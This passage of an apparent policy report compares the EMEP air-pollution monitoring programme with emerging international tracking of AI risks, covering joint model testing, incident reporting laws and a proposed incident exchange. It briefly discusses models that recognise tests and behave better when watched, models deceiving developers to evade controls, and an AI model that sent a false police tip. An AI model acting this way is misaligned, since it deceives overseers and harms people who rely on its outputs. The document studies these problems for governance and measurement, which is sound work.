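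The cooperation was short of money, but governments kept funding it. In the preamble to the financing protocol, which InforMEA reproduces, they wrote that the UN grants and their own voluntary payments had been "inadequate to support fully the EMEP work plan". They also noted the "positive results achieved so far", according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, and agreed to make their payments compulsory. According to InforMEA, the Soviet Union and the United States both signed in Geneva on 28 September 1984, the day governments adopted the protocol. Ten months earlier, the Soviet delegation had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in the same city.

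Scientists also kept exchanging data. The Oslo modellers tested their model against measurements that run from before the invasion of Afghanistan to ten months after martial law began. The Moscow and Oslo centres also compared their results for 1980. The number of stations had nearly doubled by 1985, though some Eastern ones may still have sent their data late or not at all.

The crises caused problems such as the Soviet absence from the preparatory talks for Munich and the delay to the Moscow centre's computer, but neither stopped the work.

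### The move to Ljubljana

Ukraine started the process that moved the centre from Moscow. Speaking for Ukraine at a meeting of the Convention, Stavchuk (2022, *Виступ Ірини Ставчук на нараді Конвенції ООН про транскордонне забруднення повітря*) argued that the war was directly polluting other countries' air because Russia was shelling oil depots, chemical plants and other industrial sites. She added that Ukraine had prepared its yearly emissions report despite martial law.

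Russia chaired a group that coordinated the Convention's work in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. At the Executive Body's session in December 2022, the Ukrainian delegation argued that an aggressor state that had violated the UN Charter could not hold "any leadership positions at any level" in the UN system (Belousova, *Ukraine managed to eliminate the international climate group*). Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova left the group, and Russia gave up the chair.

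Ukraine also objected to spending any of the 2023 budget on MSC-East. The European Union supported Ukraine, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2023). The EU condemned the invasion and Belarus's part in it, and proposed that EMEP's Steering Body study how to reorganise or relocate the centre's work. It did not criticise the quality of that work. It wanted to keep a geographical balance among the centres as far as possible, and said it would welcome a host further east.

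A year later the Executive Body chose the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia, as the host from 1 January 2024 (Decision 2023/1, listed in UNECE's *Recent developments under the Convention*, 2024). The new site does little for geographical balance, since Ljubljana is less than four degrees of longitude east of Oslo, where MSC-West is. At the same session, according to the Council of the European Union, the EU supported creating another centre to work with experts in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and welcomed offers from Georgia and Ukraine to host it.

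In June 2024, Russia announced that it would leave the financing protocol. TASS's *Russia withdrawing from Protocol to Transboundary Air Pollution Convention* calls this a "response measure" to the closure of the Moscow centre, which it blames on Ukraine and "all European delegations". Russia would stop paying for EMEP but stay in the Convention. It gave formal notice on 23 July, and the withdrawal took effect on 21 October, according to the United Nations Treaty Series. EMEP probably lost little money, since Russia's share of the costs was already small by 2004.

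In February 2025 the Russian government also decided not to pay its 2024 contribution to UNECE. Interfax's *Russia decides not to pay 2024 contribution to UN Economic Commission* (2025) quotes the order, which gives no reason. The decision may have had more to do with Russia's wider relations with UNECE than with air pollution.

In Ljubljana the centre had to set up its models again, by then mainly for heavy metals and persistent organic pollutants. *EMEP MSC-E activities* (Travnikov, Gačnik and colleagues, 2024) describes finding computers, installing the software and running a full year of pilot calculations for mercury and benzo(a)pyrene, which comes largely from home heating. The centre's next detailed study was to begin with Slovenia and might extend to six other Balkan countries. None of these were in the former Soviet Union, whereas its earlier country studies had included Belarus.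 The move did not stop the work for long, as the team published a full status report, *Transboundary pollution by heavy metals and POPs* (Travnikov, Garcia Arevalo and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025.

### What Russia and Belarus still report

Russia, Belarus and Ukraine all submitted their emission figures on 12 February 2024, two months after the vote to move the centre and three days before the deadline. *Inventory Review 2024* (Ullrich, Redeyoff and colleagues, 2025) counted reports from 49 of the 51 parties by June that year, more than ever before. Only Moldova and Bosnia and Herzegovina had not reported.

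The Russian report, though, covered only the main gases, such as sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and only for 2022. Belarus also reported a single year, but included metals, particles and persistent organic pollutants. Russia may not have had to report much more than it did. According to CEIP's *Methodologies applied to the technical review of emission data* (2025), parties have to report only what the Convention and the protocols they have ratified require. Russia never joined the protocols on metals or persistent organic pollutants.

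Russia and Belarus both reported again in 2025. Umweltbundesamt, the Austrian environment agency that hosts CEIP, breaks down Russia's figures for 2023 in its *Technical Annual Status Report (Stage 2) for the CLRTAP Inventory Review* (2025). Nearly a fifth of the sulphur emissions are under "other mineral products", a catch-all category from which outsiders can learn little about the source. Belarus sent revised figures for 2010 to 2022. According to Umweltbundesamt, the revision raised its reported sulphur emissions for 2010 by 17 per cent and roughly halved its reported emissions of volatile organic compounds for 2010 to 2016. Belarusian officials were evidently still working on the inventory, but corrections of that size also suggest that the earlier figures were poor.

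The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Belarus filed its greenhouse-gas tables, the *2026 Common Reporting Table (CRT)* (2026), under the UN climate convention in April, and Russia filed its inventory, the *2026 National Inventory Document (NID)* (2026), in June. Both countries therefore still compile emission figures for international treaties, although these reports concern the climate.

Submitting figures does not mean that EMEP's modellers use them. Redeyoff and Wankmüller (2025), in *Methodologies applied to the CEIP GNFR gap-filling 2025*, explain how CEIP's experts replace data that are missing or implausible. For Belarus they replaced all the main gases and particles for every year from 1990 to 2023 with estimates from the GAINS model. For Russia they kept the reported nitrogen oxides for 2010 to 2018 and the reported sulphur for 2010 to 2020, and used GAINS to extend both series to 2023:

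estimate for 2023 = last accepted figure × (GAINS for 2023 ÷ GAINS for the year of that figure)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia reported 2 million tonnes of nitrogen oxides for 2018 and GAINS shows a 5 per cent fall by 2023. EMEP's models would use 1.9 million tonnes. If emissions had fallen by 20 per cent, to 1.6 million tonnes, that figure would be 19 per cent too high.

Wartime changes are especially likely to cause such errors, because the GAINS estimates for 2022 and 2023 extend the 2015–2020 trend, adjusted for the pandemic. CEIP replaced all of Ukraine's figures in the same way as those of Belarus. The Ukrainian emissions in EMEP's models therefore do not reflect wartime factory closures or the burning oil depots that Stavchuk described.

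The maps have a similar problem. The Soviet Union had refused to show where its emissions came from, but Russia submitted a map in or after 2021. Ullrich and colleagues report that CEIP replaced it with one from an independent global database. CEIP probably did this more because of quality than politics, since it also replaced maps from Italy, Lithuania and Serbia.

If Belarus stopped reporting emissions, EMEP's calculations for the main gases would hardly change. If Russia stopped, modellers would have to keep extending figures from 2018 and 2020, and the errors would probably grow. They also apply Russia's emissions trend to its territory east of the Urals, so a mistake in the trend would affect those estimates too.

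Losing measurements would be worse, because a model cannot replace an air sample. Inventories do not show whether a country's stations are running, so it is unclear whether Russian and Belarusian stations still send EMEP their results. If they have stopped, stations in Finland, Norway and the Baltic states can detect some of the pollution that blows west, but they are too far away to replace stations inside the two countries.

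### Explaining the difference

The most obvious difference is that in 2022 members of the Convention were at war with each other. In the 1980s, Afghanistan was not a member, the Polish government imposed martial law on its own people, and the missiles deployed in Europe were never fired. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine with help from Belarus, and Ukraine was expected to contribute to a budget that paid for a centre in Moscow. That made it much harder to treat the centre as a technical matter. But all three countries continued to report after the invasion. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought each other in 2020, both reported in 2024. War between members can therefore explain why Russia lost its centre and its chair, but it does not make all cooperation impossible.

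The balance of votes had changed too, though Moscow never had a majority. Only nine of the 34 states that signed the Convention in 1979 belonged to the Eastern bloc. Today the EU and its members account for 28 of the 51 parties listed in CEIP's *Parties to the Convention*, and nine of those members were once Soviet allies or republics. This mattered mainly because the other parties had less to lose from a quarrel with Moscow. In the early 1980s a vote to move the centre might have driven out the whole Eastern bloc, which emitted much of Europe's sulphur and was about to take on a large share of EMEP's costs. In 2023 the other parties risked losing Russia and perhaps Belarus.

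Western governments may also have felt less need for a channel to Moscow. In its statements from 2022 and 2023, the EU expressed none of the fear of losing contact that Björkbom saw on both sides in the 1970s, but it did not ask for Russia's removal from the Convention either. Russia chose to stay, so both sides kept the channel open, though it is hard to tell how much either valued it.

Russia's smaller role in the science is easier to show. In the 1980s no foreign institute could have taken over the Moscow centre's work, because none had the Soviet emissions map. By 2023 the work depended much less on secret Russian data, and a Slovenian institute could take it over and publish a full report within two years. This made the move practical but does not explain its timing, because Russia's share of the budget had been small for about twenty years while the centre stayed in Moscow.

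The war therefore best explains why the parties wanted to move the centre, and Russia's reduced role explains why they could do so without serious loss. If the Soviet Union had invaded another member in 1983, the others might still have kept the Moscow centre, because they had no other way to get its figures on Soviet sulphur.

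## What joint tracking of AI risks exists in 2026?

States have built nothing for AI that resembles EMEP. As of December 2026 they have two expert reviews of published research, a network of government institutes that has tested AI models together three times, a collection of news reports on AI incidents, and an agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for such incidents. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, but the two governments rarely take part in the same arrangement:

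| | United States | China | Who pays | New data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Did not back the 2026 edition | Nominated an expert | Mainly Britain, it seems | Very little |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Voted against it | Voted for it | The UN | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Member | Not a member | Each institute, it seems | Yes, from joint tests |
| OECD incident monitor | Member | Not a member | The OECD | No, it sorts news reports |
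| US–China incident channel | Party | Party | Not announced | None published |

### Two reviews of published research

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and its second edition came out in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise him. These experts also promote the findings at home, according to the British government's notice on the report.

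The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, which supported the first edition and declined to back this one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report. No Chinese developer did, although two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the British Crown owns the copyright, so Britain probably pays most of the cost.

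Bengio and colleagues say their work synthesises existing research, except for some forecasts that drew on new studies by the OECD and another institute. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence. For example, criminals clearly use AI for fraud and blackmail, but systematic data on how often this happens are limited. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested.

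A yearly report on AI also goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but a government still relying on the February figure in December would have greatly underestimated what AI could do.

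The UN's panel is broader. Minkara, of the UN information centre in Washington, says that the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and Russia voted in favour, and Ukraine abstained.

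The panel published its first findings in July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and warned that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do. The United Nations (2026) called this the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although Bengio's first report had come out 18 months earlier. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

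The two groups have at least avoided duplicating each other's work. Bengio's team narrowed its second edition to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN panel, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Neither group can require a company or a government to provide figures.

### The institutes' joint tests

The network of government AI institutes, which was founded in November 2024, produces new measurements. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became coordinator around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

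The network had also changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* attributes the change to a new focus on the science of testing. The American institute, CAISI (2026), which hosted the San Diego meeting, promised to keep advocating in the network "for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

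The third joint test was the largest so far. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, all the members except the United States. They tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools and covered nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People who spoke each language checked the judges' decisions. In their best languages, one agent passed about 57 per cent of the tasks and the other about 35 per cent. Pass rates had reached about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise that tested conversation, though it used different models and topics.

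One judge disagreed with the human checkers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were too lenient. If people would pass 40 runs out of 100, and all 23 of the first judge's disagreements were on the lenient side, that judge would report a pass rate of 63 per cent. Two countries that used different judges could get very different results from the same model.

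In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the same hacking tasks and varied the settings. Letting the agents process 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt instead of 2.5 million hardly improved their success. But in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into faults in their virtual computers, so their scores may have been too low.

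The exercise produced real data, but nobody can use it to track a particular product because the participants published the results under names such as "Model A". They mainly wanted to learn how to test. In EMEP's terms, the exercise was closer to sending every laboratory the same sample than to measuring the air. The institutes divided the tasks among themselves, and each presumably paid for its own share.

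In summer 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, written for independent testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guide's subjects, including how to make results comparable and how to draw out a model's full abilities. Canada's institute argued separately that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons. The members plan further guidance on agents.

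### Incidents in the news

The OECD keeps a public record of AI incidents. Software searches news reports for events in which an AI system has harmed people's health, their rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure. The record also includes hazards, events that could plausibly have led to such harm. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 criteria, which governments can adopt if they wish.

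Collecting incidents from news reports is an inexpensive way to cover many countries, including China, which does not belong to the OECD. But the record depends on what journalists discover and choose to report. Dozens of newspapers will cover a chatbot that embarrasses a famous company, but none will cover a fault that an engineer notices and quietly repairs. A rise in the number of recorded incidents may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors have become more interested.

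### Duties to report

Companies know about some incidents long before the press does, and three sets of rules now require the largest developers to report them:

| | Start | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State emergency office |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | State government |
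| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU's AI Office |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that New York's duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if no harm results, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

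The European definition of a "serious incident" is wider and includes violations of fundamental rights. It also applies to Chinese developers that offer their most powerful models in the EU.

The present rules don't create a shared system, though these reports could one day contribute to one. None of the rules requires a regulator to pass reports to another government, and the public will see little. California will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027. Adding up figures from different places would be misleading, because a company might have to report one event to all three authorities and another in the EU but not in California.

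### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed later that year that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, and the Asia Society blames this mainly on how the talks were staffed.

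AI returned to the agenda through trade talks. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he wanted the two leading AI powers to move from "opaque to more transparency". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussions in that round as the first under the two countries' trade mechanism.

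Within a week, Xi and President Donald Trump met in Washington, and their governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical official statements. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

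Neither government explained much about the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, gives it one sentence, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement as light on details. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next talks as set for that month, beside an article in which Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

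This kind of channel was probably easy to accept because neither side has to let foreigners into its laboratories. It also involves no measurement, so a warning arrives only if the sender has noticed the incident, considers it serious and is willing to admit it. If a year passes without a warning, the other side cannot tell whether there was anything to report.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. An agreement in the G20 would include the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, as well as Russia and the EU. The compact is still only a proposal, and Britain has yet to persuade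 Washington or Beijing to disclose anything.

### How much computing power?

Training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to an emission figure. Legislators use it to decide which models need attention. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk.

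Developers seldom publish the number, so outsiders estimate it:

compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The training run therefore uses 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold. An outsider who knows the company owns 40,000 chips and assumes it used them all will estimate 1.4 × 10²⁶, above the threshold.

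Such overestimates seem to be common. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the training compute of the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the best in the world at the time. If Kaplan counts operations the way California does, the state's incident-reporting requirement does not apply to those models.

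The EU is better placed, because developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes the lower threshold and must keep a record of the computing power they used. The AI Office can request this record, but other governments and the public cannot. Even an accurate figure would be an imperfect guide to risk, because better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same number of operations. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms.

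### An incident that nobody counted

Gaps in incident records are harder to estimate. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

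Nobody was hurt, so this was not a critical safety incident under California's law, and it hardly threatened national security. The OECD's software could not have found it until journalists wrote about it in October. A count of July's AI incidents made in August from every source described here would have left it out.

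## Which parts of EMEP's design could carry over to AI, and which could not?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI governance with the Convention or EMEP. Most writers have looked to nuclear energy and weapons instead. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear models are prominent in proposals for safety standards, monitoring and verification, though critics object that software is harder to track than nuclear material. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also draws on aviation and shipping. An article in Lawfare proposes a US–Chinese AI hotline modelled on US–Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971.

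The closest existing environmental comparison is with the ozone agreements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends the Montreal Protocol as a partial model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the ozone treaty also began with research and left the limits to a protocol two years later. The comparison with EMEP below is therefore new. It is based on the historical record, and specialists have not yet had a chance to criticise it.

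### Measuring before promising

EMEP took its first samples almost eight years before governments signed a protocol requiring cuts. Governments could therefore join without agreeing to cuts, and could argue about methods before much money depended on the results. In an AI version, states would test systems and count incidents without accepting any limits. The network of AI institutes already does some of this, but without China.

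Such a programme would first need an agreed quantity to measure. UNECE (2019) traces EMEP to countries' need to compare their data, which were in tonnes and micrograms. The term "AI incident" has no such fixed meaning. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near misses, while the EU's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that rivals could work together on a common definition.

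Eight years would also be far too long for AI. A government can use measurement as an excuse for delay, as Britain did in 1984 when it asked for five more years of research on acid rain.

### Checking the laboratories

EMEP's laboratories all analysed samples whose composition only the organisers knew. AI institutes could do the same with a reference model, a small system that the organisers have trained to misbehave at a known rate. For example, if the model leaks a password in 20 of every 100 tasks, and one institute reports 19 leaks while another reports 12, the second institute has a problem with its methods. No company would have to hand over a commercial model for this test.

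Correcting the error would be harder with AI than it was for EMEP. Sulphate is the same substance in every sample, so one correction factor could correct all of a laboratory's results. An institute that misses two-fifths of one AI model's leaks might catch all of another's, or miss a different kind of fault.

The exercise would need a harmless subject and an organiser both sides accepted, as NILU was for EMEP. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on written protocols and verification methods than on testing models, partly because tests for skills such as making biological weapons involve secrets. Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more hopeful and calls talks between the United States and China on testing for dangerous abilities "delicate but doable". It suggests that a technique making a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even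 with an adversary. This is sensible in principle, but nobody can yet measure safety in such percentages. It would be better to start with tests for password leaks or fraud than with tests for dangerous abilities.

### A centre in each bloc

The Oslo and Moscow centres used separate models, and their results for 1980 agreed closely on where sulphur fell. An American and a Chinese centre could run the same tests on the same AI systems. Neither would need permission if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the model was secret, the home centre would have to run the tests and send only the results, much as Moscow calculated border fluxes from a map it would not share. The other centre could then examine the testing method but not the model itself.

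Each centre would need enough staff, computers and authority over companies. Asia Society warns that without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) adds that governments otherwise risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence that regulation requires.

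Having more than one centre could also help if relations break down. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argue that a central institution can be brittle, whereas a dispersed system collapses only if all its parts fail together. However, several bodies must then compete for the same scarce experts. EMEP's experience partly supports their argument, since its work survived the loss of the Moscow centre, though Ljubljana had to set up the models again. Two AI centres would be better backups for each other if both kept running the full set of tests.

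### Totals without locations

A government could report how much computing power its companies had used to train large models, without naming a company or data centre, just as the Soviet Union reported its sulphur emissions without a map of where they came from.

A rival could check whether such a figure was possible. Suppose a country has a million chips like those in the earlier training example, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Over a 90-day quarter they can perform at most about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations, so a higher reported total must be wrong. A reported total of 10²⁷ might be true, because many chips serve customers instead of training models, or it might leave out a secret training run. Outsiders estimated East German sulphur from lignite in a similar way, but nearly all the lignite was burned, while chips have several uses.

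A national total protects companies' secrets only if enough of them contribute to it. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Bucknall and colleagues consider verifying computing power a suitable subject for joint research, because confirming how much a developer used need not make anyone's AI more capable. But they warn that inspectors who visit a data centre to check its chips may also learn about its security systems.

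### Sharing the bill

As in EMEP, AI institutes could pay for their own tests and share the cost of reference models, comparisons and a small secretariat. The central budget need not be large; EMEP's was $2.1 million in 2004.

Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a scale of contributions, preferably one that did not change automatically, since Germany objected to automatic changes in EMEP's. They would also have to limit their dependence on each other's payments. EMEP could afford to lose Russia's small payments in 2024, but losing the Soviet Union's much larger share in the 1980s would have hurt the programme.

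Payment in kind helped the Eastern bloc to take part and might be useful again. Computing time is the obvious contribution, but testers might not want to run sensitive work on a rival's machines. Bucknall and colleagues mention the danger that a partner could build hidden access into shared infrastructure. Seconded staff or translation would be safer. American export controls once delayed a computer for the Moscow centre, and today's controls on advanced chips could cause similar trouble for a Chinese centre.

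### A table of who harms whom

EMEP's source–receptor matrix would carry over to AI less well than any other part of its design. It worked because each tonne of sulphur came from one country and, in the model, behaved like any other tonne. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives a patient false health information, the harm could be attributed to the United States, the company's home country or both. Splitting it equally would give a figure for each country, but those figures would come from the choice to split it equally rather than from measurement.

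Governments could keep two tables of AI incidents, one by the developer's country and one by the country of the company that deployed the system. Both would require incident records that identify the model, the detail that companies and governments are most likely to withhold. In EMEP's matrix for 2000, 13 per cent of the sulphur landing in Norway had no listed source, and in an AI table the row for incidents with no listed source might well be the largest.

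### Risks that stay inside a company

Norway could measure British sulphur at its own stations, without asking Britain. Outsiders can't measure much of the risk from AI this way, because it concerns unreleased models and faults that only the developer sees. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and found that for most types of incident, only developers can see the danger before harm occurs. Developers also have the least reason to report it.

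Self-reporting can fail badly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed it. The same paper notes that the START I nuclear arms treaty let each side station inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities. EMEP never had anything as intrusive as these inspections.

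The best reply is that anyone can test an AI system once it is on sale or its weights are public, and harm to foreign users leaves traces abroad. EMEP's outside checks were weaker than they sound, as the Polish example showed, but shared measurement was useful anyway. This reply does not work for models that companies use only internally, where a rival country would depend on the other country's reporting laws or on inspection.

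### Models that recognise a test

Sulphur dioxide behaves the same whether or not a sampler is running, but AI models increasingly recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises half its tests and follows the rules in all of those, but breaks them in 10 per cent of the others. Its measured failure rate is 5 per cent, half the rate testers should expect in ordinary use. Testers could correct the figure if they knew how many tests the model had recognised, but a model may recognise a test without showing it.

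EMEP had a milder form of this problem with its laboratories, so its checks on routine samples, such as the ion balance, were especially useful. AI testers could similarly examine a random sample of records from ordinary use. National centres could do this at home and exchange only the failure rates.

That would deal with common misbehaviour in released models, if companies kept the records and protected their users' privacy. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover personal details even from anonymised data. However, ordinary use reveals little about dangerous abilities, because most users never try to draw them out.

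### Rare and unprecedented harm

Sulphur was deposited every day, so a few years of samples showed a trend. A catastrophic AI incident might happen once or never. Even if the chance of one were 22 per cent in every quarter, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of none in three years. Three years without an incident would therefore rule out only a very high risk, and only if the risk stayed the same while the models changed.

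But some AI harm is continuous, and EMEP's method fits it better. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would presumably have had these problems anyway, so the figure alone does not measure harm from ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for unusual changes in such rates, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to adopt the same categories. Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential", for example, only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories.

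When disasters are rare, near misses provide more data. Aviation authorities have long investigated near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for recording them, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Governments could also list a few events that countries must report even if nobody is hurt, as they must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

None of this can quantify a danger that has never occurred. Critical loads let officials estimate future damage to lakes and forests, but they relied on well-understood chemistry. AI has no comparable theory linking what a model can do to how much harm will follow.

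### A quarterly incident report

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, agree to exchange incident counts every three months. Each counts the incidents involving its own companies' AI systems, wherever the harm occurs, and leaves out the names of companies and models and all technical details. Severity runs from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning severe and 5 catastrophic, as in the scale that Gomez and colleagues use. Country A sends this invented report:

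| Type | Near misses | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Levels 4–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 | 140 | 22 | 2 | 169 |
| Cyber attack | 19 | 31 | 9 | 1 | 60 |
| Harm to health | 4 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 31 |
| Model evading its controls | 40 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 53 |
| Total | 68 | 201 | 38 | 6 | 313 |

B can check part of this at home. Say its police, hospitals and newspapers know of 20 incidents that quarter in which A's systems harmed people in B. It asks A which of them are in the count, and A finds 14. If A's count includes the same share of all harmful incidents, the 245 it reported, leaving out near misses, imply a real total of:

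245 × 20 ÷ 14 = 350

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from the overlap between two catches. With only 20 incidents to compare, the real total could plausibly be from about 290 to 510. It is more likely to be above 350 than below, because the incidents B hears about are probably conspicuous ones that A's companies also noticed.

A might falsely claim to have counted all 20. To prevent this, A could include in its report a code for each incident, calculated from a short record of the date, place, type and severity plus a random number. The code reveals nothing by itself, but an altered record would produce a different code. When B asks about an incident, A has to produce a record that matches one of the published codes, so it cannot add the incident afterwards.

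B must also avoid counting the same event twice. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so later articles about the same incident can create duplicate entries. The two countries also need a common rule for counting repeated harm. Gomez and colleagues report that users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. One country might count that as a single incident and the other as thousands.

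B could verify much less about severity. It could dispute A's ratings of the 14 incidents they both know about, but A could have downgraded severe incidents that B doesn't know about to level 3. The two sides also shouldn't compare average severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats such levels as ranks, because nothing shows that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

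Trends can also mislead. A country that misstated its sulphur emissions by the same proportion every year still reported the correct percentage cut, but the share of AI incidents that companies detect may change quickly. If A's companies detect half of their incidents in one quarter and 80 per cent in the next, A's count rises by 60 per cent even if the number of incidents stays the same. Repeating the comparison of 20 incidents every quarter would help B notice the change in detection, because more of the 20 would appear in A's count.

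The last row of the table is almost impossible for B to check. When a model evades its controls inside a company and harms nobody outside, B has no incident of its own to compare. B could not tell a false report of zero from a true one, and a country that searched hard for such cases would appear more dangerous than one that did not look. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation rules, which make reporting mandatory, remove identifying details and avoid punishing those who report. Similar rules might make A's companies more willing to tell their own government, but B would still have to trust that government to pass on the numbers.

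Small numbers can also reveal what the report is meant to hide. A had only one severe cyber attack, and anyone who follows the news could probably name the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public version could give small numbers as "fewer than five" and adjust the totals so that nobody could work out the exact numbers by subtraction. B's government would need the exact figures, because the smallest numbers in the table are for the most serious incidents.
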